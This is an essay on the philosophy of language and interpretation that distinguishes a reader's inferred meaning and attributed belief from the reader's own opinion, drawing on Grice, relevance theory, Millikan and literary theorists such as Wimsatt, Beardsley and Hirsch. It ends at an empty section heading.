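# What a Reader Thinks the Author Means and What the Reader Believes

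## What an author means, what an author believes and what a reader thinks

Most readers finish a text with an idea of what its author meant and an opinion of their own about the subject. These are different mental states, and either can change without the other. For example, a reader who thinks a new bridge was a waste of money might read a newspaper column that says "The new bridge was money well spent". The reader can then tell a friend that the columnist approves of the bridge and that it wasn't worth building, without contradiction, because the first statement is about the columnist and the second is about the bridge.

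Even this small case involves five things:

- what the words mean;
- what the author means by them;
- what the author believes about the bridge;
- what the reader infers about the author;
- what the reader believes about the bridge.

Anyone who knows English can tell, without knowing who wrote the words, that they mean some new bridge brought benefits that justified its cost. The author can mean much more than that. The handbook chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating* treats the difference between what words mean and what a speaker means by them as perhaps the most basic distinction in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in particular situations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), someone turns down a lunch invitation by saying "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for", though the words themselves don't state a refusal.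 Likewise, if the column is about whether the city should pay for a second bridge, the columnist probably means that it should.

Theorists of communication distinguish two intentions an author has. The *communicative intention* is that readers recognise what the author wants to convey. The *informative intention* is that readers believe it, or at least take it seriously. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, theorists in the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice count an attempt to communicate as successful when the audience recognises the intention behind it. By that standard, the columnist communicated successfully with the reader who thinks the bridge is a waste, but did not persuade that reader.

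The *inferred meaning* is what a particular reader takes the author to be communicating, rightly or wrongly. The *attributed belief* is what the reader thinks the author believes. The two usually match, but they differ when the reader suspects a lie. For example, a reader may think a columnist is claiming that a bridge was worth building, but that the columnist believes it wasn't. The reader's *own opinion* is what the reader believes about the subject of the text, and *acceptance* is coming to believe a claim one has understood.

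None of these states determines whether the bridge was worth the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates the point with Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there.

### Five versions of the column

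In the table below the printed sentence never changes, and the reader thinks the bridge a waste in every row. Everything else can vary.

| Version | Author means | Author believes | Inferred meaning | Attributed belief | Reader's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere author, reader disagrees | worth it | worth it | worth it | worth it | a waste |
| Ironic author, reader sees the irony | a waste | a waste | a waste | a waste | a waste |
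| Lying author, reader suspects nothing | worth it | a waste | worth it | worth it | a waste |
| Lying author, reader suspects the lie | worth it | a waste | worth it | a waste | a waste |
| Sincere author, reader wrongly sees irony | worth it | worth it | a waste | a waste | a waste |

The sincere column is the plainest case of understanding without acceptance. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) gives an example of what a hearer can still learn in such a case. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who had taken Joan for an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." If Andy does not believe her, he learns nothing about Joan's finances, but he does learn what Barbara thinks and what she meant. Likewise, a reader who does not believe the bridge column learns about the columnist but not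 about the bridge.

For the ironic version, suppose that councillors had promised the bridge would be money well spent, that cracks closed it within a month, and that the columnist repeats their phrase. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, discuss a diner who tries a restaurant on a friend's recommendation, dislikes the meal and tells her companion, "The food is really succulent!" The companion may well already know that the diner dislikes the food. The diner's main purpose is to distance herself from the friend's praise. Similarly, the columnist is mocking the councillors as well as calling the bridge a waste, so "a waste" in the table is shorthand. The reader rejects the literal meaning of the words and agrees with the columnist.

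An ironist and a liar can both write a sentence they think false, but on Winner and Leekam's account, as summarised by Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, only the ironist wants the audience to realise that the literal claim is false. The traditional definition of lying requires that the speaker believe the statement false and intend the addressee to believe it true. It does not require that the addressee believe it, so a columnist who thinks the bridge was a waste but tries to convince readers otherwise is lying even to a reader who is already sure it was a waste. If that reader doesn't suspect the lie, they will think they disagree with the columnist about the bridge, though the two hold the same view.

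Readers can guard against this through *epistemic vigilance*, which means checking a source's competence and honesty, and a claim's plausibility, before accepting the claim. In developing this idea, Sperber and colleagues treat competence and goodwill towards the audience as separate conditions for being a reliable informant. A reader who thinks the columnist is sincere but wrong doubts the columnist's judgement of bridges, while one who suspects a lie doubts the columnist's honesty. Both reject the claim, so the rejection alone doesn't show what they think the columnist believes.

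Some authors care only about the attributed belief. In a case from the same encyclopedia entry on lying, a crime boss named Maximilian tells a henchman, whom he secretly suspects of being an informant, that there are no informants in the organisation. He wants the henchman to think that Maximilian believes this, but does not expect the henchman to believe it. On the traditional definition, Maximilian has tried to deceive the henchman but has not lied. Similarly, a columnist who wants a job in the mayor's office might praise the bridge only to convince the mayor, who already likes it, that the columnist admires it too.

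In the last row of the table, the reader mistakes sincere praise for sarcasm and agrees with the column only because of that misreading. The reader's three cells are the same as those for irony correctly understood, so an interviewer who spoke only to readers could not tell the two cases apart. The same is true of the sincere column and the unsuspected lie.

For *Interpretation modeling*, Allein, Truşcă and Moens (2023) paid crowd workers to write down what sentences from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post contestable opinions and invite counterarguments, meant to them. In one sentence, the author reported that many commenters blamed a certain discrepancy on women being much pickier than men about appearance. One worker took the author to believe that women are not pickier. The worker may have noticed that the author was keeping a distance from the commenters, or may have misread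 the sentence. The dataset contains no clarification from the author that would settle which.

The reader's own opinion is the same throughout the table, but it can also change. An engineer's report might convince the reader that the bridge will pay for itself, without changing what the columnist meant. A reader who learns that the columnist writes satire may revise the inferred meaning but keep the same opinion of the bridge.

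The states can vary separately and still affect one another. A reader who is certain that the bridge was a waste may doubt that any sensible columnist would praise it, and so may start to suspect irony. The *principle of charity*, which philosophers associate above all with Donald Davidson, is the rule that we should interpret others so that their beliefs are largely true or reasonable in the interpreter's view. How far the reader should follow this rule towards an ironic reading depends partly on probability.

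### Claims that an author reports or takes for granted

The columnist could also have written, "The mayor says the new bridge was money well spent," which attributes the claim to the mayor. *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse* (2026) includes a codebook, a set of rules for labelling texts, that covers such cases. Coders record whether the text states the author's thinking or someone else's, and independently record whether the text supports or rejects the position. For instance, an author can quote an opponent's view in order to attack it, so the text contains a view that isn't the author's.

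Under these rules, an author counts as holding a position only when the coder has marked both "author" and "support", which is rather strict. If a columnist quotes the mayor with evident approval, the coder marks "other" and "support", which according to the codebook means that the author does not stand behind the claim. Many readers would conclude, often correctly, that the columnist agrees with the mayor.

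A question or a denial can commit a writer to something the writer never asserts. If a columnist asks, "Does the mayor regret that the bridge cost twice its budget?", most readers will conclude that the columnist believes the bridge went over budget. *Projection* is the inference that a writer is committed to a content even though it appears inside a question or a denial. Here the reader attributes a belief about the budget to the columnist, and may or may not share it.

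### Liking an author and agreeing with one

The *attitude towards the author* is how favourably the reader regards the author, which is distinct from the reader's opinion on the subject. Someone who has enjoyed the columnist's work for twenty years can still think the bridge is a waste. Researchers often measure either the attitude or the opinion and discuss the other, and sometimes they combine both in a single scale.

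Allein and colleagues did the latter. Before writing an interpretation, each worker rated their attitude towards the author on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The instructions defined "negative" as having a negative view of the author, disagreeing with what the author said, and being unwilling to say or think the same thing or to phrase it that way. "Positive" meant the opposite of all of these, and "neutral" meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. No rating on this scale fits the loyal reader of the bridge column, who likes the columnist but disagrees about the bridge. A positive rating would be wrong about the bridge, a negative one would be wrong about the columnist, and a neutral one would be wrong about both.

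Allein and colleagues compared pairs of readers of the same sentence. For each pair, they added the difference in attitude ratings to the difference in the moral judgements that the two readers had detected in the sentence. Pairs with a larger total also tended to differ more in how they worded their interpretations, with a correlation of 0.59 for the interpretations that people had written. But the total combines liking, agreement and perceived moral judgements, so the correlation cannot show which of these is related to the wording. Testing whether *disagreeing* with an author changes what readers take the author to mean would require a separate question about agreement.

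### Which states a description of interpretation needs

Anyone who wants to describe or predict how readers interpret a text must decide which of these states the description needs. An editor who wants to know whether readers will catch a joke faces this question, as does an engineer building software to predict how people will take a post. They could record what readers think the author meant, what readers themselves think about the matter, or both, and they could add what readers believe about the author's sincerity.

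*Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013) reports an attempt to label opinion in 1,592 quotations from English-language newspaper articles. The labelling persuaded the researchers that they had to distinguish the author, the reader and the text itself. They then restricted the task to opinion stated explicitly in the text. They excluded what a journalist may convey by omitting or stressing certain facts, and the many interpretations that readers reach from their own knowledge, culture and social class. Such labels stay close to what the words mean. Other projects use an *author label*, in which the writer describes the text's meaning or feeling, or a *reader label*, in which a reader describes it.

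Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) aim for a much fuller description in *Social Story Frames*, which lists ten dimensions of response to stories on social media. It has separate dimensions for inferred meaning (the author's overall goal as readers perceive it) and for readers' own stance (how far they support or oppose any opinion the post implies). None of the ten covers whether readers think the author is sincere, so a suspected lie would be hard to record. The responses are also a language model's predictions, which 278 crowd workers then judged for how plausible each would be for many readers in the relevant online community. These judgements are about other readers, so they are not quite reader labels.

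Allein and colleagues focus on the meaning a reader infers. They collect what a reader thinks *the author* is thinking, rather than what the reader thinks. They add that the moral judgements a reader finds in a sentence need not match the reader's own judgements or the author's actual beliefs.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Theories of communication and interpretation describe what understanding an author involves, and probability models show how a reader's beliefs should affect the meaning the reader infers. Psychologists have tested whether people can understand a claim without believing it, and how far knowledge and opinion shift interpretation. Researchers have also studied how audiences take satire, news and the words of political opponents, collected texts with author labels or reader labels, and tested language models as readers. A study that questions only readers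 can fill in the right-hand side of the table above, but to establish that anyone has misread the column, a researcher also needs evidence of what the columnist meant.

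## Theories of communication: what understanding an author requires

A reader can misread the bridge column only if the columnist meant something by it. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, tried to explain what it is to mean something, and most later theories of communication either build on his answer or react against it. He first set aside a different kind of meaning. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but a column can mean that the bridge was worth the money even if it wasn't. Grice thought the difference lies in the author, who intends to produce an effect on an audience and to produce it in a particular way.

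### Grice's three intentions

Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, sets out the analysis as three linked intentions. A speaker means something by an utterance if and only if the speaker intends:

- the utterance to produce a certain response in the audience, such as a belief (the *response* clause);
- the audience to recognise that intention (the *recognition* clause);
- this recognition to be at least part of the audience's reason for responding as intended (the *reason* clause).

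So the columnist wants readers to believe that the bridge was worth it, to recognize that the columnist wants this, and to treat that recognition as a reason to believe it.

Under the recognition clause, influence that nobody is supposed to notice doesn't count as communication. In an example from Wilson and Sperber's *Relevance Theory*, a guest leaves an empty glass where the host will see it, hoping the host will conclude that the guest would like another drink. The guest wants to affect the host's thoughts but gives no evidence of wanting to, so this isn't communication in Grice's sense, whereas waving the glass at the host would be.

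Grice added the reason clause because of cases like Herod's, which Sperber and Wilson (2015) discuss in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*. Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist. He openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but Grice didn't want to say that Herod *meant* that John was dead, since the head is enough evidence without Herod's intention. But the clause also rules out ordinary arguments, as Grice himself noticed. Someone who argues "p, q, therefore r" wants the audience to accept r because it follows from p and q, not because the arguer wants them to accept it. It would be strange to conclude that the arguer doesn't mean r, especially in an opinion column, which is mostly argument.

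Sperber and Wilson drop the clause and treat telling and showing as two ends of a continuum. They develop another of Grice's cases, in which someone answers an invitation to play squash by displaying a bandaged leg. The bandage alone is weak evidence that the person can't play, so the inviter also relies on the fact that the person displayed it in answer to the invitation. A plaster cast would be stronger evidence, and the inviter would need to trust the person less. A column printed beside a photograph of a bridge's cracked pier also falls between telling and showing, because readers can see the crack but have to take the columnist's word that it makes the bridge unsafe.

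The response clause matters more for readers who disagree. Recanati argues that a speaker can assert something without intending anyone to believe it, or even to believe that the speaker does. One person can assert a claim to another when both know it is false and both know that the other knows. Recanati also quotes the philosopher William Alston on answers given just "for the record". A columnist might be sure that none of the paper's remaining subscribers will ever change their minds about the bridge, and write the column anyway. A defender of Grice could reply that an author only has to *appear* to have the intention. Recanati answers that sometimes everyone can see that the intention is missing.

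Grice's clauses define meaning, not successful communication, so a columnist who wants to be believed but convinces nobody still means something by the column. But if communication succeeds only when the audience responds as intended, the columnist has failed to communicate with a reader who understands every word and disagrees. That seems wrong, because the columnist must have communicated something for the reader to disagree with.

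### From being believed to being understood

The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term *uptake* for the audience's understanding of an utterance's meaning and force, where "force" covers such things as whether it is an assertion or a warning. Sperber and colleagues point out that he distinguished uptake from the further effects of speaking, such as persuading or alarming someone, which he called *perlocutionary*. According to Recanati, philosophers have customarily assumed since Peter Strawson's work of 1964 that Grice's ideas can be used to define what Austin called illocutionary acts, such as asserting and ordering. On that assumption, uptake means recognizing an intention of the kind Grice described, and belief is one of the further effects.

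John Searle wrote in 1969 that if I am trying to tell you something, I have succeeded as soon as you recognise that I am trying to tell you something and what it is. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish went further in 1979 by defining the intentions behind communicative acts as those "whose fulfilment consists in nothing more than their recognition". Few intentions are like this. If a neighbour recognises that I intend to lift a piano, I still have to lift it. Similarly, readers can recognise that the columnist intends to persuade them without being persuaded, but if they recognise that the columnist is *telling* them the bridge was worth it, the columnist has told them.

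If authors needn't intend to produce a belief, we still need to explain what readers recognise. Recanati starts from the idea that someone who asserts a thing typically knows it and wants to share the knowledge. He proposes that an author who asserts something intends to give the audience a reason, though perhaps not a sufficient one, to think that these typical conditions hold. The author may even expect the audience to have better evidence to the contrary. This account covers the columnist who writes for the record. It also fits the disagreeing reader rather well, since the columnist's word gives that reader some reason to think the bridge was worth it, but the reader has stronger reasons to think it wasn't.

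### What the reader ends up thinking

The distinction between the informative and the communicative intention comes from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory. They define the communicative intention as the intention to inform the audience of one's informative intention. The columnist's informative intention is to convince readers that the bridge was worth the money, and the communicative intention is to let them know that the columnist is trying to convince them of this.

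Readers fulfil the communicative intention as soon as they recognise the informative one. Wilson and Sperber add that whether readers also fulfil the informative intention depends on how much they trust the communicator. Readers can fulfil the communicative intention without the informative one because the first concerns what they believe about the columnist and the second what they believe about the bridge.

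A more exact version uses the term *manifest*. A proposition is manifest to people to the extent that they are likely to entertain it and accept it as true. The informative intention is to make a set of propositions manifest, or more manifest, to the audience. The communicative intention is to make it *mutually* manifest to the audience and the communicator that the communicator has this informative intention.

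Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and Epistemic Vigilance*, addresses a puzzle about these definitions. If "manifest" involves acceptance, it seems that nobody could understand a claim without accepting something. She answers that understanding a claim does involve accepting something, but something about the communicator. According to relevance theory, interpretation begins with a thought of the form "the speaker uttered these words" and ends with one of the form "the speaker communicated such-and-such". To understand is to accept the second thought as true. The reader of the column therefore ends up believing that the columnist is claiming the bridge was worth it. That belief contains the claim about the bridge, but the reader can hold it without believing the claim itself.

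Readers can reject a claim and still report that the author believes it. This is the main theoretical reason for representing a reader's view of the author separately from the reader's own opinion. If readers took only the thought "The bridge was money well spent" from a column, they could believe it or discard it, but those who discarded it couldn't tell a friend what the columnist thinks.

In most real cases, what a columnist communicates is less definite than "the columnist communicated that p" implies. Sperber and Wilson describe a range from determinate to indeterminate meaning. A railway official who answers a question about the next train with "12.48" means one thing, which anyone could paraphrase. Someone who calls Juliet the sun means many things, none of them precisely. At the indeterminate end, Mary opens a window at the seaside and sniffs appreciatively so that Peter will notice,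 and the most she could say about her meaning is that she wanted to share an impression. A columnist's "What a bridge!" falls somewhere in this range. If two readers paraphrase it differently, neither has necessarily misread it, because the columnist may not have had either paraphrase in mind.

### Working out a claim one is going to reject

Sperber and colleagues argue that people need epistemic vigilance because audiences and communicators have different interests. Audiences want true and relevant information, while communicators want to produce some effect, which a false statement sometimes does better than a true one. Without any defence, audiences would often be worse off for listening. They therefore propose that the same acts of communication that trigger comprehension also trigger vigilance. They compare this to walking along a crowded street, where people can trust strangers not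 to collide with them because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

When a claim conflicts with a reader's beliefs, the reader's response depends on their view of the source and how firmly they hold those beliefs. A reader who trusts the columnist and has only a vague idea that the bridge was a waste will probably give up that idea. A reader who distrusts the columnist rejects the claim instead. A reader who respects the columnist but is sure the bridge was a waste has to work out, usually consciously, how to reconcile the claim with that belief.

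The reader first needs to know what the claim is, and can't find out just by looking for something to agree with. In the exchange about champagne, when Barbara says "Joan has money", Andy could take her to mean that Joan has some money rather than none. He already believes that, so this reading would maximise agreement, but it would make her remark a pointless reply to his worry about the price of champagne. He instead takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford a bottle, which conflicts with his picture of Joan as an underpaid junior academic.

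According to relevance theory, a remark is more relevant to someone the more worthwhile conclusions it yields and the less effort it takes to process. Hearers test interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is relevant enough. But if Andy doesn't believe that Joan is well off, he learns nothing about Joan from the remark, so it is hard to see how relevance could have led him to that reading. Sperber and colleagues answer that the hearer interprets the speaker as asserting something that *would* be relevant enough if the hearer accepted it. They call this a "stance of trust" and insist that it is tentative. Interpreting a remark as if one were going to accept it does not require accepting it, even provisionally.

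A reader of the bridge column does much the same. The reader sees that by "money well spent" the columnist means the benefits justified the cost, because that would be worth knowing if it were true. The phrase could mean only that the contractors didn't steal any of the money, which even the bridge's opponents might grant, but nobody would write a column to say that.

The champagne example is invented, and it supports the conditional claim mostly by showing how badly a hearer would interpret a speaker by searching for agreement. It doesn't show that hearers never lean towards belief. Sperber and colleagues allow that the stance of trust may create a bias towards acceptance, a possibility that psychologists have tested.

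### When suspicion changes the meaning

On this account, people exercise vigilance after they have finished interpreting what was said. Mazzarella thinks they start earlier, and argues this with an example that Sperber published in 1994. Carol and John are at a party and have left their child with a babysitter, who normally goes home at midnight. Carol has arranged for the sitter to stay until one tonight. John has found out, but Carol doesn't know that he has. At half past eleven Carol is bored and says "It's late", expecting John to think that they must get back for the sitter.

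If John assumes that Carol is being honest, he will misunderstand her. She knows the sitter is staying, so he will conclude that she is talking about something else, such as the last train home. He can work out what she means only if he suspects that she is trying to deceive him.

In Mazzarella's variant, nobody is dishonest and there is no special arrangement with the sitter. John has been worrying about a delivery due that day, which Carol knows nothing about. When she says "It's late", he first thinks of the delivery. He will understand her correctly only if he takes into account that she doesn't know about it.

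Sperber had proposed that hearers have three strategies, which differ in what they take for granted about the speaker.

| Strategy | What John takes for granted | He stops at the first meaning that… | Where he understands Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive optimism | Carol is honest and competent | is relevant enough to him | in neither case |
| Cautious optimism | Carol is honest | she might have thought relevant enough to him | the delivery case |
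| Sophisticated understanding | neither | she might have thought would *seem* relevant enough to him | both cases |

Mazzarella argues that there is only one procedure, with vigilance running alongside it. When John thinks of the delivery, he checks what Carol knows about deliveries, finds that she knows nothing, and moves on to the next candidate. In the deceptive case, vigilance leads him to keep a candidate he would normally drop. He knows that Carol knows it is false that the sitter is the reason to go, but he keeps that interpretation when he spots her motive. Because he has already recognized the deception, he doesn't need to check separately whether it is really time to go. If he had decided that she meant the last train, he would still have to ask whether to believe her, because the trains might now run all night.

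The separation that Grice's successors made can survive even if judgements of honesty and competence help to decide what a reader takes the author to mean, because the relevant beliefs are about the author. John has to consider what Carol knows, what she wants and what she thinks *he* knows. His own view on whether it is time to leave doesn't matter in itself. Similarly, a reader who has seen unpublished toll figures shouldn't take "the bridge is paying its way" as a reference to them if the columnist hasn't seen them. If Mazzarella is right, the inferred meaning can depend on the belief the reader attributes to the author and on how honest the author seems, so anyone who wants to predict misreadings should record both. It doesn't follow that the inferred meaning depends on whether the reader agrees about the bridge.

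Mazzarella relies on intuitions about examples, not on experiments, but Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review research on irony that provides some experimental support. In 1997, Albert Katz and Penny Pexman found that people judged the same statement more sarcastic when the speaker had a job they associated with irony, such as comedian, than when the speaker had one they associated with metaphor, such as English professor. A later study by Pexman and Olineck found a stronger effect where the context didn't favour either reading. So beliefs about a speaker do change what people take the speaker to mean, but these were beliefs about how comedians and professors talk, which isn't quite the same as beliefs about their honesty or knowledge.

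### The objection that readers simply learn about the world

All these theories describe readers as thinking a good deal about authors. But someone who reads that the bridge will be closed on Sunday, and so plans to take the ferry, doesn't seem to be thinking about the journalist at all.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that this is the normal case. Her chapter *Direct Perception Through Language* treats understanding speech and writing as another way of perceiving things, alongside sight and hearing. Rain sounds one way on a roof, another way on snow, and another way through English, as "It's raining!". In each case, she says, the hearer perceives rain. The hearer ends up with the thought that it is raining, not a thought about what someone meant.

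Pierre Jacob explains the theory behind this in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*. Millikan thinks that forms of language survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Speakers keep using indicative sentences, the kind that state things, because these produce true beliefs in hearers. Hearers who believe what they are told are therefore doing their part in a convention. Adults can think about a speaker's intentions if something interrupts the conversation, but Millikan sees this as the exception.

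Millikan also cites evidence from young children. In a well-known test, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Most three-year-olds, asked where Sally will look for it, point to the box. She concludes that children can talk long before they have a concept of belief, so understanding speech can't require thoughts about what speakers believe and intend. Richard Breheny posed a similar dilemma in *Communication and Folk Psychology* (2006): children under four communicate competently, yet on the standard theories they seem to lack the concepts that communication requires.

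Tyler Burge, as Sperber and colleagues report his argument, holds that people are entitled to accept as true whatever is intelligible to them and presented as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. This claim concerns what people have a right to believe, so it can't establish what goes on in their minds as they read. It also separates understanding from acceptance, because it allows that a reader may fully understand a claim and have good reason to reject it.

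Mikhail Kissine defends a weaker form of the view, which Mazzarella and Vaccargiu (2024), in *Communication*, contrast with Grice's tradition. Kissine thinks most adults can reason about a speaker's intentions, and must do so to understand irony. He thinks they also have a simpler method, which relies on whatever is most accessible to them and yields the bare content. He and Olivier Klein treat vigilance as an optional filter that operates only in special circumstances, such as when a statement contradicts what the hearer already believes.

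### Jacob's reply

Jacob's strongest argument against Millikan is that hearers often can't tell from the words alone what a speaker is talking about. Someone in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago. "Everyone is asleep" is about everyone in a particular household, and the hearer has to work out which one. "John's book" could be the book that John wrote, bought, lost or can't stand. Jacob concludes that hearers can't find the right interpretation unless they represent some of the speaker's beliefs or assumptions.

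This shows less than Jacob needs. If the two people on the phone have been discussing Chicago, the hearer may think of Chicago simply because it is already on their own mind, which is Kissine's simpler method. The argument works best where the hearer and the speaker have different things in mind, as with John's delivery. Such cases show that people sometimes have to think about the speaker, but not that they always do.

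His objections to the comparison with perception are stronger. Anyone who sees a cup on a table also sees its shape, colour and distance, while a person who is told that there is a cup on the table learns none of this. Orders don't describe any fact for the hearer to perceive. People can also tell each other that there is no greatest integer, which nobody has ever perceived. No one can see or hear whether a bridge was worth its cost either, so even if the comparison suits traffic news, it fits opinion columns poorly.

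Jacob also questions Millikan's assumption that speakers and hearers mostly want the same thing. He cites Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks this is safe to assume in small communities but not on a large scale. Newspapers usually have a large readership.

Millikan could still allow for disagreement, since a sentence can have the function of producing belief and fail to perform it, just as a screwdriver can fail to turn a screw. Jacob grants this but doubts that it is enough. If believing is the hearer's part in the convention, then a hearer who understands but doesn't believe has not cooperated, and the communicative act has failed. Communication would then fail whenever a reader understands the column but rejects it, which was also the problem with taking Grice's response clause as a test of success.

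Jacob replies that the Sally test may be hard for children for reasons other than a missing concept of belief. For example, a three-year-old may think the question is about where Sally *should* look. He points to studies that ask children no questions. In one, fifteen-month-olds looked longer when a person reached for a toy somewhere other than where she believed it was, whether her belief was true or false. In another, eighteen-month-olds first tried on either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. They then watched a puppet take a toy away while a person wore a blindfold. Only those who had worn the opaque blindfold looked first to where the person would wrongly expect the toy to be. Both groups saw the same events at this stage, so a learned association between the person, the toy and the place can't explain the difference.

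I would not rest much on this part of the reply.

Related findings with infants have proved hard to repeat. In one study, an adult who didn't know that someone had swapped two objects pointed to a box and asked for the "Sefo" inside it. Most seventeen-month-olds handed over the object from the other box, as though they had allowed for the adult's mistake. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu report that later replication attempts had mixed results, and that children aged two and over did worse than the seventeen-month-olds.

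The evidence on infants' trust looks firmer, but it bears on a different part of Millikan's view. In one experiment, an adult repeatedly pointed to the wrong container while children aged 12 to 15 months searched for a toy. Over the trials, the share of children who followed the pointing fell from 87% to 33% when the adult seemed ignorant, and from 90% to 38% when the adult announced that it had been a trick. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu conclude that there is no evidence of an early stage at which children accept whatever they understand, but they call the findings far from conclusive. In other experiments, three-year-olds go on trusting informants who keep misleading them. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu also accept that infants may track reliability without thinking about anyone's mind. So the results count against automatic belief, but they don't show that infants understand a message by working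 out what someone intends.

### What is left of the distinction if Millikan is right

Even if Millikan is right about ordinary conversation, people would still have both kinds of thought, since she allows that adults can reflect on a speaker's intentions when something interrupts the flow. Disagreement, a suspected lie and a sarcastic remark all interrupt it. In all five versions of the bridge column, the reader thinks the bridge was a waste, so "money well spent" would interrupt the reader every time. The distinction holds wherever the meaning a reader infers differs from the reader's own opinion.

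We would have to give up the idea that readers form a thought about the author with every sentence. For the notice about Sunday's closure, the inferred meaning and the reader's new belief have the same content, so a single record would be enough for both. A model of how people read timetables or weather forecasts could leave out the author and lose very little.

Readers may not be able to wait until something goes wrong before becoming vigilant. Sperber and colleagues ask how people who trust by default would recognise when to be cautious unless they were already paying some attention. That attention might consist only of noticing when a claim conflicts with what they know, which doesn't require thinking about the author's intentions.

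If Millikan is right that readers think about an author's intentions only when something prompts them to, then asking "What did the author mean?" would itself prompt them. Their answers would still show what they take the author to mean once they consider it. To find out whether they consider it unprompted, a researcher would have to measure something while they read.

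## Philosophy of interpretation: whether the author's intention fixes meaning

Grice and his successors assumed that understanding an utterance means recognising what someone intended by it. Many literary critics have denied this about poems and novels, and English judges deny it about any text that leads to a libel claim. If they are right, a reader could understand the bridge column and still be wrong about what the columnist had in mind. Their denial also raises a doubt about the distinction between the inferred meaning and the reader's own opinion, because the inferred meaning is a view about an author, and it isn't obvious what it would be a view about if the author's intention didn't matter.

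### The case against consulting the author

In *The Intentional Fallacy*, first published in 1946, Wimsatt and Beardsley (1954) argued that we don't need to know what a poet intended to judge the poem. They thought the intention "neither available nor desirable" as a standard of success.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's "The Intentional Fallacy" argues that the author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do. If the poet failed, the critic has to search letters and diaries for an intention that never got into the poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought the standard undesirable because we judge a poem as we judge a pudding, by whether it works. When an opponent proposed that artists succeed if they carry out their plans, they replied that this test would make a skilful murder as much of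 a success as a skilful poem.

This argument concerns how good a poem is, and someone could accept it while holding that the poem means whatever the poet meant. Wimsatt explained some twenty years later that he and Beardsley had intended the argument to cover meaning as well.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's main example concerns the meaning of a line in a poem by John Donne. A man who is about to travel asks his lover to part from him quietly. He says that "moving of th'earth" brings harms and fears, and that men "reckon what it did and meant". The critic Charles Coffin took the moving earth to be the planet of the new Copernican astronomy, which Donne followed closely, as his sermons and letters show. Wimsatt and Beardsley think Donne was writing about an earthquake, because people reckon what an earthquake did once it is over, whereas the planet never stops moving, and because an earthquake suits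 the noisy grief that the speaker wants to discourage.

They are probably right about the earthquake, but each of these points is also good evidence of what Donne intended. The example shows that a poem's wording can be a better guide to the poet's intention than what the poet had read, but it doesn't show that the intention is irrelevant.

Another of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is a line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" that resembles one in Donne. Eliot was still alive, so a critic could have written to ask whether he had Donne in mind. Wimsatt and Beardsley say that even a clear and irrefutable reply would have nothing to do with the poem, so their objection here can't be that the evidence is poor. They hold that a poem belongs to the public because it consists of language, which is public property.

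They did not extend this to everything people write. They held that "practical messages" succeed if and only if we correctly infer the intention. A newspaper column about a bridge is much closer to a practical message than to a lyric poem, so an editor could agree with the whole essay and still ask the columnist what the column meant.

### The case against consulting the reader's reactions

Three years after dismissing the author as the authority on a poem's meaning, Wimsatt and Beardsley dismissed the reader too. In *The Affective Fallacy*, they describe a confusion between a poem and its results, or between "what it is and what it does". They argue that critics who start from a poem's psychological effects end up with only impressions. They quote Anatole France, who thought an honest critic should announce, "I am going to speak about myself apropos of Shakespeare".

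Nobody can refute a reader's report that a poem produced vivid images or intense feelings, but on their view a critic can't use it either. They concede that the more specifically readers describe an emotion, the more their description covers the features of the poem that caused it, and that such a description can help other readers.

The best-known opponents of the author's authority separated what a text means from how a reader responds to it. They were writing about feelings and images, but their argument also applies to opinions. If a reader's shiver is a result of the poem and not part of its meaning, the same is true of the reader's conclusion that the poet is wrong about death.

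### Meaning and significance

The American critic E. D. Hirsch argued in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that the author's intention fixes a text's meaning. He defined *meaning* as what the author meant by the words, and *significance* as a relation between that meaning and something else, such as a reader's values or a later event. On his account, a text's significance can change without limit while its meaning stays as it was when the author wrote.

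Hirsch's best example is Matthew Arnold, who turned against one of his own poems. In 1852 Arnold published *Empedocles on Etna*, a dramatic poem about a philosopher who throws himself into a volcano. A year later he left it out of a new collection and explained in the preface why he now thought such a subject unfit for poetry. Hirsch argues that the poem's meaning can't have changed along with Arnold's attitude, because then Arnold would have had nothing to reject.

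A reader's own opinion about the subject is only one part of a text's significance. If the bridge collapses a year after the column appears, people may quote "money well spent" as an example of complacency. The column then has a new significance for everyone, including those who always agreed with it, but the columnist's claim is still the one readers understood the morning it appeared.

Hirsch ties meaning to the author because words alone usually permit several readings, and he thinks that only the author's intention can make one of them correct. He discusses a short poem by William Wordsworth about a dead woman whom the earth carries round with "rocks, and stones, and trees". Some critics find horror in the line and others find consolation. Hobbs (1988) points out in *Against Confusion* that Hirsch defends the consoling reading by spelling out what Wordsworth believed about "the immortal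 life of nature". Hirsch and the readers he persuades can use this belief to interpret the poem without sharing it.

### Gadamer's objection

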